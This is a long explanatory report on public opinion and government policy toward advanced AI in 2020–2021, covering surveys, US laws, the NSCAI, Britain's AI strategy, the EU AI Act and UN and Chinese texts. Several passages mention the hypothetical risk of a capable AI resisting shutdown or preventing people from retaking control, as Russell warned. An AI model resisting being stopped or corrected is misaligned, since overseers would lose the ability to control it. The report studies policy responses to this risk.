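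Another result from the Sentience Institute's survey suggests that far more people can agree an issue is important than treat it as a real priority. Respondents had to agree or disagree that the welfare of robots and AIs is one of the most important social issues in the world. Pauketat (2022), in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, reports that before the results came out, users of the forecasting website Metaculus predicted that 3 to 4 percent would agree. Among those with an opinion, 30 percent agreed, or about 27 percent of all adults.

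It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans had the welfare of robots near the top of their minds in 2021. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledged that some people may have been inclined to agree in a survey devoted entirely to sentient AIs. Others may not have understood terms such as "welfare". Similarly, 58 percent of those with an opinion backed a global ban on developing sentience in AI, although only 35 percent of respondents thought that sentient AI could ever be possible. Such high support suggests that people were reacting to a disturbing idea as they read it, although someone can reasonably want to ban something that may turn out to be impossible.

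The tendency to agree cannot explain everything, though, since only 37 percent of those with an opinion supported legal rights for sentient AIs. A crude correction is to assume that the 27 percent who endorsed the statement about robot welfare would have endorsed nearly any serious-sounding claim about AI, and to subtract them from the 63 percent who saw a possible threat to future generations. That leaves 36 percent, close to the 34 percent who expected harm in GovAI's more balanced question. The match may be partly luck, but about a third is a reasonable guess at how many Americans really expected AI to do harm on balance, even if they rarely thought about it.

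### Outside the United States

Opinion in other countries varied much more than it did among Americans. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for a British safety charity, covered 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories in 2021. Interviewers described AI as machines or robots that can "think and make decisions on their own" and asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country in the next 20 years.

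In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), 39 percent of respondents worldwide said AI would mostly help, 28 percent said it would mostly harm, and 30 percent had no opinion or didn't know. In Eastern Asia, 57 percent expected help and 13 percent harm, while in Eastern Africa 22 percent expected help and 51 percent harm. Americans were almost evenly divided, with 32 percent expecting help and 34 percent harm. They were more pessimistic than people in most other countries with large AI industries. In China, 56 percent expected help and 13 percent harm, and in Germany, 59 percent expected help and 20 percent harm.

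Lloyd's Register Foundation suggested that people in leading countries expected to share in the economic gains. That does not fit the United States, and the charity pointed to religion as a possible reason. Among Americans who said religion was important in their daily lives, 25 percent thought AI would mostly help, compared with 43 percent of other Americans. This is only a correlation, but worldwide it held among people with the same level of education.

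Technical news from the period seems to have had no effect on these views. In the countries that Gallup surveyed in both 2019 and 2021, the share of people who expected AI to help went from 40 to 39 percent, and the share who expected it to harm went from 30 to 28 percent. GPT-3 and DeepMind's protein-folding success of November 2020 both came between the two surveys.

The European Union had also asked people in Eurobarometer, its regular opinion survey, whether they agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Zhang and Dafoe put the same statement to Americans in 2018 to compare the answers. In GovAI's table, 88 percent of people in the European Union agreed, as did 91 percent in the United Kingdom and 82 percent in the United States. These figures are useful mainly as a warning against reading too much into such answers, because hardly anybody wants a powerful technology to be managed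 carelessly. The answers stayed about the same when Zhang and Dafoe randomly changed the wording to mention only AI or only robots.

The World Risk Poll is more revealing, because its interviewers also asked people to name, in their own words, the greatest source of risk to their safety. The most common answers, according to PreventionWeb's *World risk poll 2021* (2022), were road accidents (13 percent), crime and violence (12 percent), health problems other than Covid-19 (10 percent) and Covid-19 (7 percent). AI was not among them, although 28 percent of respondents expected it to do more harm than good in their country.

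Covid-19 scored only 7 percent on the open question, though the world was plainly not ignoring the pandemic in 2021, so a low score does not by itself prove a lack of attention. The question was also about personal safety, which advanced AI did not yet threaten. But Covid-19 dominated the news and people's daily routines, while most Americans in early 2020 hardly ever saw a post about AI.

People were concerned when asked, but most were not thinking about advanced AI. Perhaps a third of Americans expected it to do harm, and a majority would say they were worried if a pollster asked, but only a few percent would have brought it up themselves, even in a conversation about AI. Elected officials had little reason to fear that voters would punish them for neglecting it.

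## The United States government in 2020 and 2021

Voters were not pressing the federal government about advanced AI in 2020 and 2021, but members of Congress were becoming interested in AI very quickly. Members wrote mostly about research funding, competition with China, jobs, bias and deepfakes. A federal law enacted in January 2021 did mention AGI, in part of a sentence about the duties of an advisory committee.

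### How fast AI rose in Congress

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) tracks congressional interest with figures from Bloomberg Government, a data service.

| Years | Congressional documents mentioning AI |
|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | 17 |
| 2017–2018 | 149 |
| 2019–2020 | 506 |
| 2021 only | 295 |

The total rose almost thirtyfold in four years. At the pace of 2021, the next two-year total would have been about 590.

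Bloomberg Government's analysts produced these figures by counting bills, committee reports and Congressional Research Service (CRS) reports that contained at least one AI keyword. CRS is the in-house research staff of Congress. Stanford HAI labeled the figures as mentions in the Congressional Record, which is confusing because the Record is the transcript of what members say on the floor, and the totals don't include speeches.

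Members of Congress did not write most of these documents. The previous year's AI Index gave a slightly lower total of 486 for 2019 and 2020, made up of 173 bills, 70 committee reports and 243 CRS reports. CRS researchers therefore wrote exactly half. They write for members of Congress, so their reports are still a sign of interest, but a weaker one than bills.

Members of Congress also mentioned AI more often in speeches. *Artificial Intelligence: Background, Selected Issues, and Policy Considerations* (Harris, 2021), a CRS overview, reports that a search of the Congressional Record for "artificial intelligence" found at most nine mentions a year between 2011 and 2016, and 129 in 2020. The search counted several mentions during one event as one, and it missed speakers who said only "AI". A similar search by Stanford HAI found 132 mentions in 2021, so talk about AI on the floor may already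 have been leveling off while the paperwork kept growing.

Members of Congress proposed 130 bills on AI in 2021, compared with one in 2015. Three of the 2021 bills, about 2 percent, became law, which is an ordinary rate because Congress passes only a few percent of all bills introduced. State legislators proposed 131 AI bills that year and passed 26.

Civilian agencies' spending on AI research and development also rose, reaching $1.53 billion in the 2021 fiscal year, 2.7 times the 2018 figure. Estimates of military spending on AI differ widely. Bloomberg Government searched the Defense Department's 2022 budget request for AI keywords and counted $10 billion, while the department's own figure was $874 million. The larger figure can include the cost of the drones in a drone program that uses some AI.

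### One law that mentions AGI

The most important AI law of the period was the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. Congress, 2020). Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas introduced the House version in March 2020, with five cosponsors from both parties. Congress later folded the legislation into the annual defense bill, which President Trump vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI. According to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021), the House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87, and the Senate did so by 81 to 13 on New Year's Day 2021. These votes don't measure support for the AI legislation, because the same bill covered $740 billion of defense spending.

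The act, which appears in the United States Code as *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), aims to keep the United States ahead in AI research, make it the world leader in "trustworthy" AI, prepare workers for the technology and coordinate the work of federal agencies. To pursue these aims, Congress created a White House office, a committee of agency officials and an advisory committee of outside experts.

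The outside experts must advise the president on thirteen matters. The third is the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". This was a small step forward. The National Science and Technology Council had recommended in 2016 that a federal subcommittee track milestones in AI, and now the law required the experts to report on progress toward the most important one.

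But Congress treated AGI as a scientific milestone and did not connect it with any danger. Safety appears separately, in the tenth item, which requires the advisory committee to say whether the initiative deals adequately with "ethical, legal, safety, security, and other appropriate societal issues". The sections that set the initiative's purposes and create its office and committees do not mention alignment or loss of control. Congress covered police use of AI in much more detail, requiring the advisory committee to set up a subcommittee on it to consider bias, facial recognition, data security and civil rights.

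The experts also started late. Their first report was due within a year, by January 2022, but the secretary of commerce did not appoint them until that April, so nobody did this part of the job in 2021.

The act defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Those objectives are where Russell saw the danger. The drafters can't be faulted for taking them as given, because a legal definition has to settle which systems a law covers. Still, a reader could learn the official meaning of AI from this act without suspecting that the objectives might be a problem.

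Two former White House officials discussed the act that March in Stanford HAI's *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Michael Sellitto called it the most substantial set of AI provisions Congress had yet produced. Andrew Grotto said the cynic in him wanted to say that Washington had "figured out how to spell AI", though he also saw a rare level of initiative. They were most enthusiastic about a plan to give university researchers access to computing power, and about an order to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a framework for managing AI risks. Neither man brought up AGI, and Grotto's examples of AI risks were accidents with automated vehicles and doctors' reliance on a diagnosis from an AI model. When asked about the most important priorities in AI policy, Sellitto said governments should turn their many statements of principle into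 specific requirements for medical devices, hiring and self-driving cars.

### The other laws and the executive branch

Harris identified at least three more laws from 2019 and 2020 with provisions on AI. The AI in Government Act was meant to help federal agencies use the technology. It set up a center of expertise in the agency that handles government purchasing and property, and it called for a new or updated job category for AI specialists. It also required the White House budget office to advise agencies on removing barriers to AI and on dealing with discrimination and "any unintended consequences" of using it. Here the quoted phrase refers to software that an agency might use to process benefit claims or review documents. Because the phrase could also describe Russell's concern, a search for "unintended consequences" would turn up this law even though it deals with a different subject.

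The deepfake law, the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, is much narrower. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network makes fake pictures or other material and a second tries to tell them from real ones, which trains the first to make better fakes. Congress directed the National Science Foundation and NIST to support research on detecting such fakes. The remaining law created a program at the Export-Import Bank to help American companies compete with China in AI and other technologies. As Harris summarizes them, neither law concerns AGI, alignment or loss of control.

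In November 2020, the White House budget office sent federal agencies a memorandum with ten principles for regulating AI in the private sector and told them to look for regulations that hindered AI. In December, President Trump issued an order with nine principles for the agencies' own use of AI, which included keeping it "safe, secure, and resilient" and monitoring it regularly.

Alignment appears in one federal document that was in force throughout 2020 and 2021, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The Obama administration published the plan in 2016, and the Trump administration updated it in 2019. Under the plan's fourth priority, the safety and security of AI systems, both versions included a short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The passage called for research on systems that might one day rewrite their own software, including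 ways to confine them during testing and to check that they still pursued their designers' original goals.

This is the clearest evidence that the warnings had influenced federal policy. But the plan was a guide to what agencies might fund, and the passage gave no agency a budget or a deadline. The passage was also easy to miss. The list of the plan's eight priorities that Harris gave Congress included safety but did not mention controlling machines that improve themselves.

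### What the research service told Congress

Harris's overview, dated May 19, 2021, is a good guide to what a member of Congress or a new aide could easily have learned about AI at the time. In the one short passage on general AI, Harris wrote that most analysts considered it unlikely "for a decade or longer". Some researchers thought engineers could reach it by gradually improving existing methods, while others expected it to require a breakthrough.

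That was a fair summary of opinion, and more open than the cover letter to the 2016 White House report. "A decade or longer" could mean as early as 2031, but Harris did not discuss what might happen then.

The overview mentions superintelligence once, in a quotation from an unnamed "expert" who thought the most dangerous thing about AI was people's readiness to trust it too much. A footnote identifies her as Melanie Mitchell, a skeptic about superintelligence, writing in the *New York Times* in 2018. The overview leaves out the warnings about superintelligence that Stuart Russell was giving, and cites him only for the standard AI textbook he co-wrote. Congress had taken part of an earlier definition of AI from that textbook.

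The overview does not discuss alignment or loss of control. One footnote cites an article called "Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem", and "control problem" is Bostrom's term for the difficulty of restraining a superintelligence. But Harris cited the article for automation bias, which is people's tendency to believe a computer over their own senses. The word "align" appears in a sentence about coordinating AI plans with 5G phone networks.

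Harris reported that some people wanted to slow the development and use of AI until there had been more research and preparation, while others wanted the government to support it without delay. The concerns she listed just before this were biased decisions, systems whose workings cannot be explained, scarce data, too few trained workers and outdated laws, even though the disagreement sounds like the later debate over pausing AI.

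The main policy issues in the overview were jobs and AI talent, international competition, technical standards, and ethics and bias. Congressional committees had held hearings on similar issues, covering facial recognition, deepfakes, discrimination in lending, counterterrorism and the use of AI to trace Covid-19 contacts. "Rise of the Machines", a 2018 white paper on AI by two House members, shared its title with a *Terminator* film. Its recommendations included more research funding, retraining for workers and a review of privacy law.

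CRS mentioned AI in more than 200 reports in 2019 and 2020, so one overview can't represent all of its work on the subject. Some of the other reports, such as the one on AI and national security, covered subjects that Harris deliberately left out. But Harris's overview was the general introduction, and it didn't mention the possibility of losing control of AI.

### The National Security Commission

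The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had more time and expertise than any congressional committee. Congress created it in a 2018 defense bill, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners. The commission published its final report on March 1, 2021.

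Congress gave the commissioners a much broader definition of AI than the House of Lords committee had used. It included systems that act "without significant human oversight" and systems "designed to think or act like a human". This definition allowed the commissioners to consider advanced AI, so if they passed over loss of control, their terms of reference were not the reason.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was asked how to "advance the development" of AI for national security, and it called the result a strategy for "winning the artificial intelligence era", according to *The Final Report*. In a passage that The Washington Times quoted, the commission wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". It wanted the government to spend billions of dollars more on AI. It also complained that the government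 was unprepared for threats that other countries or criminals might pose with AI, such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and disinformation, according to ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*.

AGI is a small part of *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the NSCAI chapter that explains the technology. "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence" is the last of its five research frontiers, after subjects such as teamwork between people and machines and computing on small devices. The commissioners observed that AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies", fundamentally different from human abilities.

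The commissioners had noticed GPT-3, and wrote that AI was difficult to forecast because five years earlier few people would have predicted systems whose prose was almost indistinguishable from a person's. That difficulty is a good reason to prepare for several possible futures, including one in which general AI arrives early. The commissioners instead drew the optimistic conclusion that no slowdown was in sight, "only new horizons for deployed AI". The chapter ends with the prospect of better translation, faster disaster response and an AI that "empowers humanity".

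The commission was concerned about control of AI where weapons were involved. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) has a chapter on the risks of autonomous weapons and another on "establishing justified confidence in AI systems". In the final report, the commissioners urged the United States to affirm publicly that only human beings could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. This is a serious safeguard that would be useful against an advanced AI as well as a faulty simple one. But it deals with the authority that people choose to give a machine, and does not address Russell's concern that a machine could prevent people from taking that authority back.

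The emphasis on China also mattered because people who believe they are in a race have a motive to treat caution as a disadvantage. By 2021, competition between countries was the main argument for developing AI faster.

### What policy papers were about

Congress also gets ideas from think tanks, universities, companies and campaign groups. Stanford HAI tracked 55 such organizations in the United States and counted their papers that made specific recommendations on AI policy. They published 273 in 2020 and 210 in 2021. The 2021 total was still about three times that of 2018.

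The earlier AI Index shows that the most common main topics in 2019 and 2020 combined were innovation and technology, international affairs and security, and industry and regulation. Ethics, bias and privacy came up more often as secondary topics than as main ones. By 2021 the most common category was "privacy, safety, and security", followed by innovation and then ethics.

Despite the category's name, its first place does not show that policy experts had begun to worry about AI safety. Stanford HAI defined the category by eight keywords: anonymity, GDPR (the European Union's privacy law), consumer protection, physical safety, human control, cybersecurity, encryption and hacking. Only "human control" has an obvious connection with advanced AI, and it fits a paper on military drones or self-driving cars equally well. A paper on encrypting hospital records would count the same as one on keeping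 control of a superintelligent machine. None of the 17 categories was specifically for AGI or existential risk, so the published figures do not show how many papers dealt with either.

The choice of organizations also affects the counts. The 55 included OpenAI and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, either of which might write about advanced AI, but not the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute or Russell's center at Berkeley, which were among the American groups most likely to do so. The 55 also included CRS, so a CRS report could be counted twice, as a policy paper and as a congressional document.

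### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

In December 2022, the United States enacted its first law dealing directly with the risk of human extinction. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, the two senior members of the Senate's homeland security committee, had introduced a bill on global catastrophic risk that June. The pandemic had recently shown how badly prepared the government was for a worldwide disaster. Like the AI initiative two years earlier, their proposal became law as part of the annual defense bill, which President Biden signed on December 23.

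The bill was introduced five months before ChatGPT came out and became law less than a month after, so it was not a response to the new public interest in AI. Its vocabulary came from the small field that Bostrom and Ord had helped to create. Federal law now defined "existential risk", a term Bostrom had introduced twenty years earlier.

The act required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. They had to report to Congress within a year, and then every ten years, with expert estimates of how likely the worst threats were and how much damage they would do. The government also had to plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The act covered severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and accidents or attacks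 involving emerging technologies.

AI belonged in the last group. Congress gave it no section of its own and put no obligations on the companies developing it. The definition of existential risk covered only human extinction, so it was narrower than the one most researchers use. A future in which people survived but permanently lost control to machines would have counted only as a global catastrophe.

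Even so, the law now required officials to estimate the danger that the White House had said in 2016 should have little impact on policy. The research organization RAND carried out the first assessment for the government, covering AI and five other subjects. It was due in December 2023 and appeared in October 2024.

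## Britain, the European Union and international bodies in 2020 and 2021

In September 2021 the British government published its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". In it, the government said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously (p. 60). Stuart Russell had been warning about this danger. The US Congress had mentioned AGI in law that January, but only as a scientific milestone.

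### What the British government promised

Earlier in the strategy, the government conceded that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept" and that AI's promises had been about 20 years away since the 1950s. But it said concern about non-aligned systems was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". It supported this with a link to a 2016 article that Russell and Allan Dafoe had written in reply to Oren Etzioni's poll of AI fellows. The government's "first focus" was on the effects of existing systems, but it took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch the technology and take the possibility of AGI seriously.

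The two passages and the two related items in the final list of actions total about 4,100 of the strategy's 158,600 characters, or 2.6 percent. Much of that text is about deepfakes, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on the economy. The five sentences in the passages that name AGI make up about 0.6 percent of the document.

The passage on page 60 is short, but it may still matter because it came with promises. The table below lists those promises and what the government reported the following summer in its *National AI Strategy – AI Action Plan* (2022).

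| Promise | Deadline | Reported in July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning to raise awareness of AI safety | 6 months | Nothing |
| Coordinate an assessment of long-term AI safety and risks across government | None given | Nothing |
| Work with security officials, the military and researchers on preventing catastrophic risks | 12 months or more | Nothing |
| Monitor progress in AI more precisely and promptly | None given | New data on the size of the AI industry |
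| Publish the Ministry of Defence's approach to using AI | 3 months | Done |
| Use the National Security and Investment Act against "potentially concerning actors" | None given | The act was in use |

The government kept the promises it made about defense and foreign investors. The National Security and Investment Act gives ministers real power to intervene in takeovers that might harm national security, including those of AI companies. The Act governs who owns a company and does not address whether the company can control what it builds.

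If the Office for AI had set up a horizon-scanning team, the government's progress report would surely have mentioned it. The report covered work large and small, including the Rural Payments Agency's use of AI to update a crop map of England, £117 million for training doctoral students and £8.5 million for research on AI ethics and regulation. The omission doesn't prove that officials did nothing, and some work with the security services may have been secret.

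That same month the government told regulators to concentrate, when dealing with AI, on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). A regulator could easily have counted AGI among the hypothetical risks. The first large sum came in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, when the government gave £100 million to a taskforce. It set up the taskforce largely to build British capability and only later turned it toward safety.

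Before 2023, Britain had acknowledged the risk but had not publicly reported any staff or money for dealing with it. It is unclear why Britain acknowledged the risk, since neither the press nor voters had been asking it to.

### Who had asked for it

In September 2019, two months after becoming prime minister, Boris Johnson asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for the old or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie and colleagues note that no policy immediately followed.

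Parliament did not take up the prospect of machines turning against humanity either. In December 2020 the House of Lords published a follow-up to its 2018 inquiry, warning that there was "no room for complacency". The peers recommended explaining to people how AI used their data, setting national standards for ethical AI, retraining workers, teaching regulators about the technology and creating a cabinet committee to direct AI policy. The committee's first job would be a five-year strategy to prepare society "to take advantage of AI rather than be taken advantage of by ...".

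The recommendations around that phrase were about skills, data and institutions, although the phrase itself might suggest a fear of losing control. In February 2021, the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) addressed the recommendations in similar terms. On jobs, for instance, it cited a forecast that automation would displace 75 million jobs worldwide by 2022 and create 133 million. AGI did not come up in the exchanges on these subjects, but the national strategy mentioned it in September 2021.

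The pandemic helps to explain the change. It had shown ministers how much harm an unlikely disaster could do, and in March 2021 they published a review of foreign and defense policy that promised to prepare for "low-probability, catastrophic-impact" events. A small group of researchers had suggestions ready. On June 2, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a new think tank concerned with extreme risks, published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther 2021), with Toby Ord among its lead authors. *Future Proof* openly aimed to influence the coming AI strategy.

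They concentrated on engineered diseases and AI because policymakers already knew more about climate change and nuclear war. For AI, they distinguished misuse, accidents and slower damage to society, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies. They also wrote that human-level AI would be an extreme risk if it did not share human values. They rated the government's attention to AI "amber", meaning some but limited. They wrote that officials often discussed bias and transparency but spent very little on foreseeing the full range of risks that worried safety researchers.

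Their proposals were cheap:

- £600,000 a year to track and forecast progress in AI
- £1.5 million a year to bring technical experts into government
- £200,000 a year to test the safety and security of AI systems throughout their lives
- £35 million a year for computing power that researchers could use free of charge for safety work and socially beneficial projects

They also wanted Britain to promise never to put AI in its nuclear command systems and to change its definition of an autonomous weapon. The Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Ord and his coauthors thought this required almost human-level intelligence, so no weapon in existence or development would have qualified, including the drones the definition was meant to cover.

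In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues told ministers that hundreds of scientists had given 2040 as their median date for human-level AI. The larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers had estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. The definitions differed, but a minister who read only *Future Proof* would have thought experts expected the technology about twenty years sooner than many of them did.

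The proposals received some press coverage. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended the report to leaders everywhere. UnHerd (2021), a British opinion site, admitted that its two most likely causes of catastrophe might still "sound like science fiction". The government would say much the same of AGI in September.

In July, Penny Mordaunt, the minister in charge of a planned resilience strategy, urged the government to follow the work of the "Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity", evidently meaning the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked. She wanted officials to better understand "the prospects of humanity against AI", according to *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) that Ord wrote with the heads of CSER and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

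The national strategy came out two months later. In it, the government promised to monitor AI progress and evaluate its own technical expertise, two commitments that closely match the first two AI proposals in *Future Proof*. The strategy did not mention the cost, which *Future Proof* put at £2.1 million a year for both. By its own figures, the government had invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014, or roughly £300 million a year.

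Given the match and the timing, these researchers probably influenced the text, but so did others. The government gave most of the credit to its AI Council, a group of advisers from industry, universities and the public sector, whose main request in January 2021 had been for a national strategy. Nobody has published an account of who drafted the sentences on AGI.

If the researchers did get AGI into the strategy, they did it by persuading a few officials at a good moment. That was a quick way to change the document, but it left the promises with few defenders when ministers changed their priorities, because hardly anyone else was waiting for the results.

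### The risks that Britain planned for

In December 2020 the Cabinet Office published a new edition of the National Risk Register, the public version of Britain's classified National Security Risk Assessment. It covered emergencies such as pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks and cyberattacks, but not AI, which first appeared as a risk in the August 2023 edition.

Planners left advanced AI out of the register more because of their five-year timetable than because of any judgment about the danger. According to *A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks*, a set of notes about "transformative AI" written in Britain in 2019, the register then included events with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in Britain within five years.

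Ord had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten over a century. If that risk were spread evenly, the chance in any five years would be about 1 in 200, a hundred times the threshold. But almost nobody expected advanced AI by 2025, so someone who accepted Ord's figure could still leave AI off the list.

By 2021 the House of Lords had set up a committee on risk planning. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord told the committee that unaligned AGI was one of the extreme risks facing humanity, and asked for a deputy national security adviser to take charge of such risks. In its December 2021 report, the committee criticized the government's security assessment for neglecting risks that develop slowly or are unlikely to occur "within the next two years". It called for a government chief risk officer and an Office for Preparedness and Resilience.

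A two-year horizon suits emergency planners, who use the register to decide how many pumps, vaccines or hospital beds they may need soon and who can't stockpile anything against AGI. But a danger that takes twenty years to arrive may also take twenty years to prepare for, and under this system no minister was responsible for it until it was close. Listing a risk didn't guarantee good planning either. In the register in use when Covid-19 arrived, the estimate for a new infectious disease other than influenza was up to 100 deaths.

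The 2019 notes also contain a reasonable argument against official recognition, even though the writer was worried about advanced AI. Governments are more likely to accept responsibility for a risk when experts agree on it, and experts did not agree on this one. The writer therefore doubted that a government would be sensible to recognize the risk yet. In a comment added in 2022, the writer went further and said that governments did not need to recognize existential risk from AI explicitly, as long as their rules for present systems would still work if much more dangerous ones appeared.

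The White House had made a similar argument in 2016, saying that fears about superintelligence should make little difference to policy. The 2022 version is more demanding, because somebody has to check each new rule against the more dangerous systems. The British government had said that its National Resilience Strategy would review its approach to emerging technologies, which could have covered some of this work. In December 2021, the strategy was due the following spring, according to the UK Government's *Public Response to Resilience Strategy* (2021). The government published it in December 2022 as a "resilience framework". Ord and Dannreuther welcomed the government's "new-found attention to extreme risks" but said that the country now needed "a concrete plan of action".

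### The European Union's proposed law

The European Commission was much further along with regulation. It published a white paper on AI in February 2020, and in April 2021 it proposed the AI Act, a law that would apply to any company selling AI systems in the European Union.

The Commission sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. It proposed to ban a few uses outright, such as government "social scoring" of citizens. The next category, high-risk uses, included safety parts in products such as medical devices and sensitive tasks such as sorting job applications, marking exams, scoring credit and checking travelers at borders. Providers of high-risk systems would have to control the quality of their data, document how the system worked and ensure that people could oversee it. For a third group, including chatbots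 and deepfakes, the only requirement would be to tell people that they were encountering such a system or its output. All other systems, which the Commission expected to be the great majority, would face no new obligations. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to €30 million or 6 percent of their worldwide sales, whichever was higher.

Regulating programs by their purpose is sensible when each program does one job. A mistake in recommending songs does little harm, while the same kind of mistake in rejecting job applicants can ruin someone's prospects. A regulator can be strict with the hiring program and leave the song recommender alone, even if their code is nearly identical.

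Assigning duties according to a system's purpose works badly for a model like GPT-3, which has no particular purpose. If a small company in Lyon adapts GPT-3 to rank job applicants, it has chosen a high-risk use, so it becomes the provider and must account for the data behind the system. However, OpenAI chose that data, and the company has never seen it. OpenAI could answer the regulator's questions, but it arguably doesn't have to, because it never specified a high-risk purpose. More companies end up in this position when a model has more uses.

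A very capable machine with a badly chosen objective could be dangerous whether it was sold to manage warehouses or to write advertisements. Like Congress, the Commission assumed "human-defined objectives" in its definition of AI. It also wanted the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. That is a good rule for an ordinary machine, but the proposal had no test for whether a more capable one would resist being stopped. The Commission did not mention AGI, although the EU's expert group had done so in a footnote to its 2019 guidelines.

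In the summer of 2021, the Future of Life Institute asked lawmakers to cover AI systems with many purposes, which the EU's proposed AI law did not address. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, took up the question that November. Slovenia, which held the presidency, circulated a draft with a new article on "general purpose AI systems", the first official text to give them a place in the law. Under this draft, selling such a system would not by itself bring it within the law, so its makers would be mostly exempt. Whoever put the system to a regulated use would take on the duties.

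France, which held the Council's next presidency, proposed in May 2022 that the makers should have obligations of their own. The Council agreed on a version of this on December 6, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Governments had been negotiating the point for a year by then, and ChatGPT had more influence on what followed, when lawmakers added special rules for the most capable models.

### The United Nations, UNESCO and China

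Three more texts from the autumn of 2021 could have dealt with advanced AI. In September the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for international cooperation. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* notes that he used the terms "existential risk" and "long-termism", both favored by the researchers around Bostrom and Ord. He listed advanced technologies among the possible sources of extreme risk, along with diseases, nuclear weapons and environmental disasters. He proposed a special envoy for future generations and a Futures Lab that would report regularly on catastrophic risks.

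Guterres also called for regulating AI so that it would be "aligned with shared global values". The phrase was part of a proposed agreement on digital policy that also covered internet access, data protection and misleading content online, and "aligned" probably meant little more than "in keeping", rather than what safety researchers mean by alignment. The plan mentioned both existential risk and AI, and its readers could connect them, but Guterres did not explain how people might lose control of a machine.

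In November 2021, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI with the support of 193 member states. It covers topics including privacy, discrimination, the environment and education. Two of its principles are relevant to advanced AI: people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and an AI system can never replace final human responsibility. Like the American commission's advice on nuclear weapons, these principles concern the authority that people choose to give machines. The recommendation does not discuss AGI and is not binding.

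China's text came closer to addressing control of AI. In September 2021 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms for "new generation" AI. Most of them concern fairness, privacy, honest research and the responsible use of products. But one requires AI to be controllable. It specifies that people must be able to shut a system down at any time and that AI must always remain under human control, which on its face is what Russell wanted.

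The meaning of this norm depends on which AI systems the committee had in mind. It also gives people the right to refuse an AI service or stop using one, which suggests the committee was thinking more of consumer apps than of superintelligence. But principles published in China in 2019 had called for continuing research into the risks of more advanced AI in the future, so the idea was familiar there. The 2021 norms included no guidance on how developers should control a system that had become more capable than they were, and no penalties.

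### Words and powers

Of these official texts, only Britain's strategy named AGI as a risk, and it provided no new money or legal powers to address that risk. The European proposal included very large fines and new national supervisors, but for uses of AI such as hiring and border control. Guterres proposed new offices for thinking about the future, though UN members still had to agree to them.

Legislatures were also talking about AI more. Stanford HAI searched the parliamentary proceedings of 25 countries for "artificial intelligence" in their own languages and found 1,323 mentions in 2021, 7.7 times as many as in 2016. Spain had the most mentions in 2021, with 269, followed by Britain with 185 and the United States with 132. Britain had the most from 2016 to 2021 as a whole, with 939.

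The growth is too large to be explained by the method of counting, but the ranking of countries is less reliable. For China, the researchers searched only the premier's annual report to the National People's Congress, because full proceedings were not available. The website listed for Belgium belongs to the Brussels regional parliament. Stanford HAI published no separate figure for AGI, either in these counts or in the American ones.

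The laws these countries passed give a better idea of what legislators had in mind. The number of laws mentioning AI rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. Those that Stanford HAI described dealt with AI as it already existed. Russia set up a five-year experiment in Moscow that let AI systems process anonymized personal data. France ordered a study of the environmental effects of new digital technologies, including AI, and Belgium arranged for ethical advice on tools for job seekers. In Britain, a 2020 spending law allowed Ofqual, the exam regulator, to explore using AI to improve the marking of important exams. Students held street protests against Ofqual's grading formula that same year.

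## How attention grew from 2022 to 2026

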